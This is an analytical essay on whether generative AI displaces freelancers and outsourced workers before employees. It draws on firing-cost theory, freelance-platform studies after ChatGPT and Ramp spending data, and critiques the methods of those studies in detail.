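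If the company in the example were sure that the AI worked and would keep working, it should dismiss the employee now, because the saving is so large. With an interest rate of 10% and 7% of staff leaving each year, as in several of Bertola's charts, postponing the $40,000 dismissal for a year would save $4,000 in interest. The 7% chance that she resigns first is worth another $2,800. But the company would give up $45,000 in savings to gain that $6,800.

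So firing costs cause a long delay only when the firm has doubts. Bertola compares the decision to exercising a financial option. A firm that dismisses staff after a bad year will regret it if the next year is good, while waiting keeps the choice open. Bell (1996), in *Adjustment Costs, Uncertainty and Employment Inertia*, extended the model to firms that expect present conditions may be temporary, and found that employment is then considerably more persistent. A company might have similar doubts about an AI that does well on this year's manuals if next year's machines will have new parts and safety rules.

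Experience should settle many of these doubts, so premise 2 suggests that staff cuts will be delayed, and the delay could end abruptly. In Bertola's model, each dismissal costs the same, so a firm gains nothing by spreading its cuts over time. It may leave a department alone for two years and then make all its cuts there at once.

In the model in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (Bentolila and Bertola, 1990), firing costs affect firms' willingness to fire more than their willingness to hire, and slightly raise average employment in the long run. These costs directly benefit people who already have jobs but not applicants, because a firm pays no firing cost when it decides not to recruit.

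### Outside workers as a buffer

Some firms may use outside workers partly so that they can cut them first. Stonebridge's *Labour Market and Human Resource Planning Certificate Course* reproduces a 1984 article in which John Atkinson, of the Institute of Manpower Studies in Britain, described a "core" of permanent employees and a "periphery" around it. In his model, core employees have skills that the firm can't easily buy, and they accept changes in their duties in return for security. The periphery grows when business is good and shrinks when business slows. Atkinson expected firms to buy work from outside when it is not at all specific to the firm, whether it is highly specialised, like systems analysis, or mundane, like office cleaning.

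Surveys of American employers support part of this. In *Why Employers Use Flexible Staffing Arrangements*, Houseman (2000) found that employers most often said they used temps, contract workers and other flexible staff to deal with changes in workload and absences among regular employees. Many also used agency temps to try out candidates for permanent jobs, and saving on benefits was another important reason. Abraham's *Flexible Staffing Arrangements and Employers' Short-Term Adjustment Strategies*, based on an earlier survey of more than 400 US employers, found that four-fifths considered temporary and on-call workers important for absorbing swings in workload. But these workers supplied only 1.5% of total labour at the average organisation that used them, so the buffer was usually small.

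Few firms seem to have planned a split between core and peripheral workers in the way Atkinson described. *Core and periphery in employers' workforce strategies*, which analyses British surveys from 1987, found that only a small minority of employers had a conscious strategy of this kind, and that those employers didn't use unusually many peripheral workers.

There is also evidence that using outside workers doesn't generally protect a firm's permanent staff. In *External Churning and Internal Flexibility*, Cappelli and Neumark used a 1997 national survey of US workplaces and found that those with more temporary and contract work also had more layoffs and dismissals among permanent staff. This doesn't prove that temps make permanent jobs less secure, because a business with unstable demand may both hire more temps and lay off more employees.

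A firm that drops its temps during a seasonal dip in January keeps its employees because it expects to need both in June. If AI permanently reduces the work, the firm has no such reason to keep surplus employees once the temps have gone.

Still, AI can end a company's need for freelancers without fully automating their work. Suppose the coffee-machine company needs 50 manuals translated a year and its staff translators can handle 40, so it sends ten to freelancers. If AI makes the staff a quarter faster, they can do all 50. The freelancers lose all ten manuals, even though the AI can't finish one by itself and the company hasn't changed anyone's job.

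This helps answer the objection to premise 2 that employees have been using AI without waiting for a reorganisation. In *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's Project NANDA, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) found that workers at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. AI may well reach employees' tasks before a manager decides anything about freelancers. But an employee who finishes early still costs the same, so the company saves money only if it gives her something else useful to do. Work that it would otherwise have paid an outsider for is an obvious choice. If staff keep the extra time for themselves, or spend it on work that nobody used to do, freelancers lose no work.

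### "Vendor swap" or "reorg"

In *Services*, an essay from March 2026, Julien Bek of the venture capital firm Sequoia presents premise 2 as sales advice. He tells founders of AI start-ups to sell finished work instead of software, and to begin with work that companies already outsource, because those companies have accepted that outsiders can do the work, have a budget for it, and are already paying for a result. Bek therefore calls replacing an outsourcing contract with an AI-based service a "vendor swap", and replacing employees a "reorg".

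Bek's main example is Crosby, a company that sells non-disclosure agreements directly to the businesses that need them. Most companies already pay outside lawyers to draft these agreements, so Crosby can compete for that money without asking a client to dismiss anyone.

Sequoia makes money when start-ups like these grow, and the essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch. It describes a plausible sales strategy with examples, but gives no data on which customers switched or how long they took. Bek also doesn't expect employees to be safe for long, because AI services that start with outsourced work should eventually take over the larger market of work that companies do themselves.

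When a client switches vendors, it still buys the service from outside, and the jobs disappear at the old supplier. That fits the claim that people in outsourced work are affected first, but the client's total spending on outside services may barely change.

Large outsourcing contracts are rarely as easy to leave as the switch from outside lawyers to Crosby, which Bek calls "frictionless". Many have minimum terms and exit fees, and in the worked example a $40,000 exit fee would have the same effect as $40,000 in severance. A client that signed a five-year contract when ChatGPT appeared may be tied to it until November 2027. A permanent employee may therefore be cheaper to cut than an outsourcing company in the second year of its contract.

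An outsourcing contract ends on a known date, after which the client can leave without paying an exit fee, whereas an employee's severance usually grows the longer she stays. Minimum contract terms should therefore delay AI's effect on outsourcing and concentrate it around renewals. They hardly protect freelancers, because few have a contract that runs beyond the current project.

Clients may also prefer to stay with their current supplier. The head of procurement at a global consumer-goods company told Challapally and colleagues that its BPO partner already knew its policies and processes, and that the company would rather wait for that partner's AI version than switch to an unknown vendor. Lindbeck and Snower's theory applies here too, because a supplier that is costly to replace gains some of the market power that insiders have in the labour market.

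That protects the supplier's revenue more than its workers. If the supplier introduces AI, it can keep the client and employ fewer people, but it has to pay the firing costs that the client avoided by outsourcing. Outsourced staff with permanent contracts may therefore lose their jobs no sooner than the client's own employees would have.

Large companies were slow to put AI into their processes. In the first half of 2025, Challapally and colleagues found that 60% of organisations had looked at AI systems built for specific tasks, 20% had tried one and only 5% had one in successful use. The top barrier they recorded was staff's unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about output quality. The fastest mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from a trial to full use, while companies with revenue above $100 million took nine months or longer.

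These numbers come largely from 52 interviews and a survey of 153 senior leaders, and both AI models and companies' experience with them have changed since. Most of the barriers apply as much to replacing a supplier as to replacing staff. But the barriers suggest one reason freelancers may be affected before large outsourcing companies. A café owner who needs a product description can try a chatbot the same afternoon, without asking an IT department or a procurement committee.

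### Shrinking without dismissals

A firm can avoid most of the costs of cutting staff by waiting for people to leave, since dismissal rules generally don't require severance when a worker quits. Bertola notes that after the first oil shock, firms in the large European economies hired and fired very little, but employment still fell substantially through attrition.

The result in the worked example reverses if the employee resigns, so an empty post can be a better target for AI than a freelancer's contract. The company no longer has to pay $40,000 to dismiss the employee. Recruiting a successor might cost $20,000, the same as taking a former employee back, but trying the AI first gives the company a two-in-three chance of avoiding that expense. The expected gain over one year is $33,300, compared with $20,000 for replacing the freelancer.

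This seriously limits premise 2, which covers people who already have jobs but not those who would have been hired next. Attrition is slow, though. If 7% of staff leave each year and none are replaced, a department takes between nine and ten years to halve. Hiring data should therefore show the effect well before payroll headcounts do.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) separates the two routes in a computer simulation of a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems apply for the same jobs as people and cost 70% as much. A firm dismisses a worker if an adequate AI is available and the saving over 12 periods is greater than the firing cost. The AI saves 0.3 of a wage per period, or 3.6 wages over 12 periods, which is enough to cover a firing cost of 2 wages but not one of 8.

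Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without. When the firing cost was 2, AI reduced the number of people in work by 12.2 on average. When it was 8, firms dismissed nobody, but 5.0 fewer people were in work because firms had used AI to fill openings that people would otherwise have filled. Fofanah attributes the other 7.2 jobs lost at the lower firing cost to layoffs. In this market, high firing costs prevent more than half of the job losses but don't stop firms from using AI to fill openings.

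When AI cost as much as a person, firms again dismissed nobody, yet 27.7 fewer people had work. Cheap AI had led firms to expand, and some of the new positions went to people. With expensive AI, firms had less reason to grow, but AI systems still filled many of the openings. The result hardly changed when Fofanah let AI systems apply to only one firm per period. The systems still applied every period and accepted any wage, and the screening software that rejected some qualified people never rejected them.

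A simulation like this can show that a result follows from its assumptions, but not how many jobs firing costs save in France or Japan. Fofanah says that the results are not estimates for real markets. The model keeps wages fixed and represents each AI's capability with a single number. It also has no freelancers or outsourcing companies, so it can't test whether firms cut the work they buy before they cut staff. It supports the narrower point that preventing dismissals doesn't stop AI from reducing employment.

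Competition can also eliminate jobs that firing costs protect. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an industry in which some firms use only people and others only machines. Once AI production becomes cheaper, the machine-only firms can drive the others out of business, so unemployment that had been rising gradually may suddenly jump. For example, a translation agency that kept all its staff because dismissing them was too expensive could lose the coffee-machine company's contract to a rival that had never hired a translator.

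## What happened on freelance platforms after ChatGPT

Premises 1 and 2 should hold best on freelance platforms. Most jobs there come with a brief, and a client can stop hiring without paying severance. The sites also leave a detailed public record, from which researchers have collected millions of dated job posts and work histories. They can compare the data from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

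### Fewer job posts

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) sorted about 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from one large platform by the skills clients asked for. They compared writing, software and engineering, which they expected language models to affect, with data entry, video and audio work. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the first group fell by 21% relative to the second. Writing posts fell by 30%, software and web development posts by 21%, and engineering posts by 10%.

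Posts for data entry, video and audio work were falling too. The averages that Demirci and colleagues report imply that posts fell by roughly 30% in the exposed categories and 12% in the others. The 21% is the relative difference, since 0.70 divided by 0.88 is about 0.79. Two other methods, which rely less on the assumption that both groups would have moved in parallel, give an estimate of about 16%.

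Liu, Xu and colleagues found almost the same drop, 22%, in a sample of 1.6 million jobs (*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, 2023). They divided the jobs into 1,083 small markets by skill and compared the markets closest to language models' abilities against the rest. The two teams probably studied the same website, so the second result adds less confirmation than one from a different site would. Neither team names its website, but their samples start and end within two months of each other, and one team counted 2,712 different skill tags and the other 2,719.

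*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) seems to cover a different platform, since the number of posts there was growing. The researchers grouped more than 3 million posts into 116 clusters of similar skills. With help from an AI model, they labelled 12 clusters as substitutable, meaning that a non-expert with ChatGPT could do the work about as well as a freelancer. They labelled 45 as unaffected and 59 as complementary, meaning that an expert could use ChatGPT to do the work in half the time or less.

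After ChatGPT's release, posts in the substitutable clusters fell by 24% relative to the unaffected ones. More than half of that gap came from growth in the unaffected clusters, where posts rose by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues subtract 17 from 24 and conclude that substitutable posts fell by 7%, but the changes should be multiplied, which gives a fall of about 11% (0.76 × 1.17 ≈ 0.89). Clients therefore posted somewhat fewer writing and translation jobs than before, and many fewer than they would have if those categories had grown like the others.

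The losses were uneven. Job posts for "About us" pages fell by 59%, for real-estate texts by 52% and for blog content by 20%. Translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while translation involving Arabic or Hebrew held up better, as did fiction and scripts for explainer videos. Language models were better at the major Western languages, so this is roughly what one would expect if clients were using ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers.

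Teutloff and colleagues also split the posts by how long clients expected the work to take. Posts for substitutable jobs of up to three weeks fell by about 25%. The estimates for longer jobs were smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This comparison of short and long jobs within the same kinds of work fits the idea that small, self-contained jobs are easiest to replace. But the estimates for longer jobs are imprecise, and a three-month writing contract probably includes harder writing as well as more of it.

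### Why 2% and 21% can both be right

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) used the work histories of about 92,500 Upwork freelancers to compare those offering writing, proofreading and copy-editing with those in less exposed occupations. In the five months after ChatGPT's release, the writers and editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less on the platform.

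That figure measures jobs per freelancer, so it isn't directly comparable with the 21% fall in posts. Suppose a platform has 1,000 writing posts and 500 writers. If clients cut their posts to 790 and 80 writers leave, posts fall by 21%, but posts per remaining writer fall only from 2 to 1.88, or 6%. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their sample leaves out people who had closed their accounts. They also used a different platform and a different comparison group.

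Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, measured both jobs per freelancer and total filled posts on one platform, with construction designers as the comparison group each time. Business writers accepted about 8% fewer jobs each, while the total number of filled writing posts fell by 24%. The drop in filled posts means that freelancers lost work. A drop in all posts would be weaker evidence, because Demirci and colleagues saw clients award as few as a quarter of them, so the missing posts might never have led to a hire.

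The 2% is also smaller than the actual loss per freelancer because of how it was calculated. Economists often study percentage changes by taking logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and most freelancers on Upwork get no new job in a typical month. Hui and colleagues therefore used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which turns 0 jobs into 0 and 1 job into 0.88. Suppose 20 out of 100 freelancers get one job each in a month, and later only 18 do. The number of jobs has fallen by 10%, but the average of the transformed numbers falls from 0.176 to 0.159, a difference of about 0.02, which looks like a fall of about 2%.

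Their other results suggest that something like this happened. A freelancer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, which they describe as a drop of about 10%. Those who did get work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these results imply that the number of jobs per freelancer fell by more than a tenth.

The same problem can exaggerate the effect on earnings. Qiao and colleagues report that translators took on 9% fewer jobs and earned 30% less, while web developers took on 6% more jobs and earned 67% more. Suppose 22 out of 100 developers earn $500 in a month and the rest earn nothing, and later 28 earn $500. Total earnings rise by 27%. But if a researcher adds $1 to everyone's earnings, because zero has no logarithm, the average logarithm rises by 0.37, which looks like a 45% rise in earnings. So the 67% probably reflects more developers finding any work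 at all, rather than the typical developer earning two-thirds more. When Qiao and colleagues constructed the comparison group another way, the effects shrank to about 15% lower earnings for translators and 23% higher for developers.

| Study | Platform and period | Affected work | Comparison group | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, July 2021 to July 2023 | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, video, audio | 21% fewer posts |
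| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Markets with high AI exposure | Markets with low AI exposure | 22% fewer posts |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, January 2021 to September 2023 | 12 substitutable clusters | 45 unaffected clusters | 24% fewer posts |
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Writing and editing | Less exposed occupations | 2% fewer jobs and 5.2% lower earnings per freelancer |
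| Qiao and colleagues | Unnamed, May 2022 to October 2023 | Translation; web development | Construction design | 9% fewer jobs per translator; 6% more per web developer |

### Work that grew

Demand for some freelance work grew. In Teutloff and colleagues' data, job posts for building AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled, and posts for machine learning rose by about a quarter. Overall demand for the types of work that complement AI hardly changed, because gains in some offset losses in others.

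The evidence on programming is contradictory. Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in posts for software and web development, while Qiao and colleagues found that web developers got more jobs. Their comparison groups probably explain part of the difference. Qiao and colleagues looked at 13 kinds of work, and 10 of them gained relative to construction design. The largest gain in jobs per freelancer, about 24%, was in photography. ChatGPT is unlikely to have helped photographers that much in 2023. More likely, construction design was doing badly, perhaps because rising interest rates had slowed building. In that case, web developers gained less than Qiao and colleagues estimated, and translators lost more.

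Qiao and colleagues also offer a theory of why AI might first help freelancers and then hurt them. In their model, *n* freelancers sell the same service, and AI can do a share *a* of the tasks involved. AI lowers a freelancer's cost per unit of work from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. But it also lets some clients do without her, which lowers *S*(*a*), the most that any client would pay. The price falls by *b* for each extra unit that the freelancers sell between them. Each freelancer then sells

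*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)].

As AI improves, *q* rises as long as a freelancer's costs fall faster than *S*(*a*). The point where the two fall equally fast is the "inflection point", and beyond it every improvement in AI reduces how much she sells. For example, suppose there are four freelancers, with *c* = 100, *b* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 300 − 200*a*². Without AI, each sells 40 units. When AI can do a quarter of the tasks, each sells 42.5, which is the peak. When it can do all of them, each sells 20.

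The model implies that an occupation can go from gaining work to losing it, but not back. To test this, Qiao and colleagues estimated the additional effect of GPT-4, the stronger AI model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Writers and translators, who had already lost work, lost more. Information security, financial planning, customer service and legal work went from gains to losses, and no occupation went from losses to gains.

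These results only weakly support the theory. The estimated losses in customer service and law were too small to distinguish from zero, and the evidence in the other two fields was weak. Only three of the 13 occupations started with losses, so there were few chances to see a recovery. The theory also assumes that better AI always shrinks the market. If cheaper translation led companies to publish in more languages, *S*(*a*) could rise, and translators could recover.

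New work involving AI replaced little of the freelance work that disappeared. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhu, Tyson and Hui, 2025) covers 1.8 million Freelancer.com posts from January 2022 to April 2024. Posts that mentioned generative AI rose from 15 a day before ChatGPT's release to 29 a day afterwards. The paper's totals imply that all other posts fell from about 2,600 a day to under 1,900. The AI posts had larger budgets but made up less than 2% of new posts. About half of those involving ChatGPT were for building it into software.

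Zhu and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's release increased AI-related posts by 750 a day, about 26 times the number clients were actually posting. They used difference-in-differences with all other posts as the comparison group. This assumes that the daily number of AI-related posts would otherwise have fallen by roughly 740, as the number of other posts did, even though it started at only 15. Nearly all of the estimated effect is therefore the decline in other posts. The other studies avoid this mistake by comparing percentage changes, but their results also depend on what happened to the comparison group.

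### Who lost the work

Hui and colleagues found no sign that reputation protected experienced freelancers. Writers and editors with above-median past earnings lost slightly more jobs than the others, a further 1.2%, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. The pattern was clearer among designers after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022. Designers with above-median past earnings lost a further 7% of their jobs and 14% of their income.

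INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release about the published article, quotes Hui as saying that each 1% increase in past earnings brings an additional 0.5% drop in jobs and 1.7% drop in monthly income. If this is literally true, a writer who had earned 10% more than a colleague would lose an additional 5% of her jobs and 17% of her income. Those figures are hard to reconcile with average losses of 2% of jobs and 5% of income, so the units in the press release may be wrong.

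In a Brookings article, Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers can now use AI to produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay for a strong record. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that freelancers with a strong record had more work to lose, since most freelancers get no job in a typical month. The sample also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by April 2023. If weaker freelancers were more likely to do so, the sample understates their losses.

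Beginners lost work in the complementary clusters, where Teutloff and colleagues found that posts asking for novices fell by about 15%, while those asking for more experienced people hardly changed. They suggest that firms' own junior staff became more productive with AI and needed less outside help, as in the earlier example of the coffee-machine company's staff translators. The platform data can't confirm this because they don't cover what clients' employees were doing.

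Competition for the remaining jobs increased. Liu and colleagues found that bids fell by 17% in the exposed markets but jobs fell by more, so the average job attracted about 14% more bids. Even so, Demirci and colleagues found that, among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets in the exposed categories rose by about 6% relative to the comparison group. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid.

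Average budgets can rise without any freelancer being paid more. If a client used to post one job for $50 and another for $250, and now does the first with ChatGPT, her average budget rises from $150 to $250 while her total spending falls. The increase in job complexity was also tiny in the 2024 draft, where the number of skills per post rose by about 0.5%.

Some freelancers responded by bidding on different kinds of work. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 people who bid for work both before and after ChatGPT's release. On average, these freelancers bid more on programming jobs afterwards, and those whose previous work was most exposed to ChatGPT shifted furthest. ChatGPT can write code, so it may have made programming easier to enter while reducing demand for their old work. But those who moved mainly had better ratings and higher earnings per bid. They also earned more after moving, although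 that could be because more capable people chose to move. This part of the study excludes nearly two million others who bid during the period, most of whom had tried the platform only briefly.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Online freelancing grew quickly during the pandemic, but by late 2022 that boom was fading and central banks were raising interest rates. Either could have reduced freelance work even without AI. Total posts on Freelancer.com fell by more than a quarter, but posts grew on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied. One site's total is a poor measure of the whole market because clients can move between sites.

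Because the studies compare categories within a platform, a general slowdown could explain the results only if it hit writing and translation much harder than data entry or video editing. Young companies short of money may cut blog posts first, but higher interest rates would not easily explain why translation into German fell while translation into Arabic mostly did not. Demirci and colleagues also found that job posts fell most in categories where people were searching Google for ways to use ChatGPT.

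The timing of the fall in design work is further evidence that AI caused it. Image generators became widely available in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Demirci and colleagues found that posts for graphic design and 3D modelling had already fallen by about 13% relative to the comparison group by November, and by 17% over the full year. A slowdown could explain this pattern only if it had hit designers in the summer and writers in the winter. When the researchers repeated their analysis using false release dates for the AI tools, they found no significant effect.

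A platform's own decisions are harder to rule out as a cause. If a site raised its fees on small contracts, clients would post fewer short jobs, and the drop could be mistaken for clients using ChatGPT for short writing jobs. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out changes in pricing or marketing, although traffic to the site stayed roughly constant. Similar falls on more than one platform make this explanation less likely, since different companies would have had to make similar changes at the same time.

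Clients may also have left the platform but kept the freelancer. Someone who has found a good translator on Upwork can pay her directly next time, or even employ her. None of these studies would show that she still has the work. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers work on several platforms at once. These departures could explain the results only if writers' clients began leaving in larger numbers than other clients just as ChatGPT appeared, which seems unlikely.

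AI may also have affected the comparison groups, if clients spent their savings on other freelance work (premise 3). Teutloff and colleagues' data can be used to estimate how much that could matter. The unaffected clusters received about 20,300 posts a week, and the substitutable ones about 4,800. If every client who stopped posting a substitutable job posted an unaffected one instead, the unaffected clusters would have grown by about 12% without AI, not 17%, and the fall in substitutable posts would be about 20%, not 24%. Most of the effect would therefore remain even with complete respending within the platform.

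If clients spent their savings on other freelance work, that could matter more for Demirci and colleagues' estimate, because their affected categories had nearly four times as many posts as the comparison categories. Even a small share of the money saved on writing and software could have noticeably raised the number of posts for video, audio and data entry. But if ChatGPT also replaced some data entry, the true effect on writing would be larger than they estimated.

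### After 2023

None of the studies in the table has data from after October 2023. They cover a time when clients mostly used AI by asking a chatbot for text, well before agents could finish a meaningful share of whole freelance projects. The effect was growing during that period. Compared with construction designers, translators in Qiao and colleagues' sample were accepting about 7% fewer jobs in January 2023 and about 12% fewer by October. The effect may have since levelled off, because many of the simple writing jobs were already gone, or kept growing as better models took on new kinds of work.

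Later accounts suggest that some kinds of freelance work have kept shrinking while others have kept growing. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork data showing that AI was replacing low-complexity, repetitive work while increasing demand for AI-related jobs. Upwork earns money when clients hire on its site, so it has an interest in reporting growing demand. In *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (April 2026), Stephany wrote that many people now use ChatGPT to polish a speech, translate a document or design a logo, when they would once have hired someone online. This fits the earlier studies but doesn't measure how much further the decline has gone.

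The Axios article also reports that companies were hesitating to hire full-time knowledge workers because they didn't know what AI would be able to do, which counts against the claim that freelance and outsourced work falls first. In Bertola's theory, firms that face firing costs and an uncertain future are slow to hire as well as slow to fire. A company that needs a writer now but may not need one next year has a good reason to use a freelancer. Freelancers can therefore gain work, as well as lose it, because they are easy to drop. If so, the net effect of AI on freelancing depends partly on how many jobs companies would otherwise have filled with employees, which platform data can't show.

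### Earlier than what?

The studies are good evidence that generative AI reduced demand for some freelance work within months, but they don't show that freelancers were affected first, because none of them includes employees. If companies had also cut their vacancies for staff writers by a fifth in the same eight months, every number in the table would be the same.

The researchers generally assumed that AI would affect freelancers first, which is partly why they chose to study platforms. Qiao and colleagues expected its impact to appear on freelance markets before it reached more stable full-time jobs. Hui and colleagues thought that language models were still too new to replace full-time jobs but might already have an effect on Upwork. Teutloff and colleagues expect ordinary labour markets to follow a similar pattern more slowly, because of contracts and severance laws. These expectations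 are reasonable and close to premise 2, but finding an effect on freelance platforms doesn't show that there was none in other jobs.

Even with matching figures on vacancies, the clients who post freelance jobs might differ from the employers who advertise vacancies. The 541,828 clients in Demirci and colleagues' main sample posted an average of just over two jobs each in two years. Like the café owner and unlike the coffee-machine company, many probably had no writer or designer on the payroll and no intention of hiring one. When the café owner writes her own website text with ChatGPT, a freelancer loses work, but she hasn't chosen to replace a freelancer before an employee.

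## Do client firms replace freelancers with AI or hire them for different work?

Premise 3 is that clients mostly keep what they save by using AI, or spend it on something other than outside work. Payment records can at least partly test this, but job posts can't, because they don't show what a client does after it stops posting.

### Following the client's payments

Ramp issues payment cards to companies and pays their bills, so it has a record of what they buy and from whom. Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, used these records to track firms' spending on seven freelance platforms (Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal, PeoplePerHour, Arc, MarketerHire and Catalant) and two AI companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. The study includes only firms that paid a platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

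Out of every $100 that firms spent in late 2021, 66 cents went to freelance platforms. By the third quarter of 2025, that had fallen to 14 cents, while the amount going to the two AI companies had risen from nothing to $2.85. More than half of the firms that had used platforms in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them in the same quarter of 2025.

These totals don't show that AI replaced the freelancers. The AI companies gained more than five times as much of the firms' spending as the platforms lost, so most of the AI money must have come from elsewhere. For example, a software company may pay OpenAI to run a chatbot inside its product, which is work that freelancers didn't do before.

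It is also unclear how many of the firms would have stopped using platforms anyway. Many clients hire a freelancer for one project and never come back. If just 6% of clients left for good each quarter for reasons unrelated to AI, more than half would be gone after three years. The sample leaves out firms that first used a platform in 2023, so new clients couldn't replace those that left.

Stevens's main test therefore compares firms that relied heavily on platforms before ChatGPT with firms that used them lightly. Learning to use AI has a fixed cost, and a firm with a large freelance bill has more to gain from paying it. Stevens sorted the firms into four groups by the platforms' share of their spending in the second quarter of 2022, and estimated

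*s*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *δ*ₜ*E*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *s* is the share of firm *i*'s spending that goes to platforms in quarter *t*, *α* is the firm's usual level, and *γ* covers anything that affected all firms in that quarter, such as a slowdown. *E* is the firm's exposure group, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, *δ*, is the difference-in-differences estimate. Stevens ran the same regression for the AI companies' share.

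By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the AI companies' share had risen by 0.8 points more. In the second most exposed group, the platforms' share fell by 2 points.

The paper's description of the groups doesn't fit these results. It defines the most exposed firms as those that spent at least 75% of their money on platforms, and the next group as those that spent between 50% and 75%. If about half the firms in the second group had stopped using platforms, its average share would have fallen by 25 points or more. More likely, each group contains a quarter of the firms, and the percentages are percentile ranks. In that case, many of the "most exposed" firms spent far less than 75% of their money on platforms.

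### Three cents or thirty?

Stevens concludes that the most exposed firms replaced each $1 of freelance labour with $0.03 of AI. But the paper's two main estimates, 0.8 and 15, give a ratio of about 0.05, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. The difference may arise because Stevens recalculated the ratio on 500 random resamples of the firms, and a typical ratio from those can differ from the ratio of the main estimates. The paper also describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which fits $0.04 to $0.05, while $0.03 would mean a 33-fold saving. Firms in the second group spent $0.30 on AI for each $1 they cut from freelance platforms, a saving of only about threefold. Stevens suggests that the true ratio lies between the two groups' figures.

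These figures don't measure the price of having AI do a freelancer's work, because the regression compares shares of spending, and a share can fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 a quarter, including $10,000 on freelancers through Upwork. Three years later it spends $500,000 a quarter, including the same $10,000 on Upwork and $4,000 on AI. Upwork's share has dropped from 20% to 2%, and AI's has risen from zero to 0.8%. By Stevens's method, the firm seems to have replaced each dollar of freelance labour with about four cents of AI, even though it still pays its freelancers the same amount.

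This can't explain everything, because the firms' total spending on platforms also shrank from about the third quarter of 2024. But that decline began nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, and the platform studies found fewer posts within months of the release.

The ratio also leaves out the work that clients do themselves. Suppose a client replaces a $1,000 freelance job with $30 of AI use, but an employee who costs $40 an hour spends eight hours writing prompts and correcting the output. The job then costs the client $350 rather than $30. Stevens acknowledges that the data don't include the engineers a firm may hire to build and maintain its AI systems.

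Stevens also left out Google, Microsoft and Meta, because Ramp can't easily separate what firms pay them for AI from what they pay for other products. The figures also exclude AI features in translation or design software and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves. These omissions make AI look cheaper than it is. But some of the payments to OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to do with freelance work, which makes AI look more expensive. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the safest conclusion is that AI cost these firms less than the freelancers did, by an unknown factor.

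### Would heavy users have cut back anyway?

A more basic problem is that Stevens sorted the firms by their freelance spending and then measured how much that same spending fell. Freelance spending is irregular. A firm may spend a lot while it rebuilds its website, then very little for a year. Firms that happened to be in a busy period in early 2022 end up in the most exposed group, and their spending will probably fall afterwards whatever happens with AI, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

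To see how large the effect could be, suppose every firm switches at random between half-years in which it spends 18% of its money on freelancers and half-years in which it spends 2%. Firms spending 18% in early 2022 go into the top group, and those spending 2% go into the bottom group. By late 2025, half of each group is spending 18% and half 2%, so both groups average 10%. The top group's share has fallen by 8 points and the bottom group's has risen by 8. The regression would show a relative fall of 16 points, slightly more than the 15 Stevens found, even without AI. Real spending is probably less erratic, but some of the 15 points must come from sorting firms by their early-2022 spending.

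Another problem is that the most exposed firms seem to have been moving away from platforms before ChatGPT appeared. Stevens reports that they spent a significantly larger share on platforms in late 2021 than in early 2022. Regression to the mean alone would produce the opposite, because firms picked for their heavy platform use in early 2022 should have used platforms less both before and after. Some may have been young companies that started out with freelancers and then hired staff. Stevens replies that the later fall was much larger and lasted longer, but a company steadily outgrowing its freelancers would show the same pattern.

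The AI results are less vulnerable to this problem, because no firm was spending much on AI in early 2022. Firms that had relied more on freelancers went on to spend more on AI, and increased that spending sooner. This is what one would expect if AI was replacing freelancers, although technology start-ups may simply be more inclined to use both.

### Where did the rest of the money go?

Because the shares of a firm's spending add up to 100%, if the platforms' share falls by 15 points and that of the two AI companies rises by 0.8 points, the share of everything else must rise by 14.2 points. Stevens doesn't break down this other spending, but premise 3 depends on what it includes. It could include advertising, rent and other software, which would support the premise, but it could also include agencies and freelancers whom the firm now pays directly, which would undermine it.

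A reader of Ramp's newsletter objected that platforms are the bottom of the freelance market. Most companies the reader knew had taken on more contractors over the previous two years because they were under pressure to keep headcount low. Those contractors typically had ongoing relationships with the company, while platforms supplied one-off tasks. The reader admitted this evidence was anecdotal, but suggested a good way to check it, by comparing the platform payments with the number of 1099 forms, which US firms file for the contractors they pay. If the reader is right, firms replaced the cheapest outside work with AI and hired more contractors for ongoing work, partly to avoid hiring employees.

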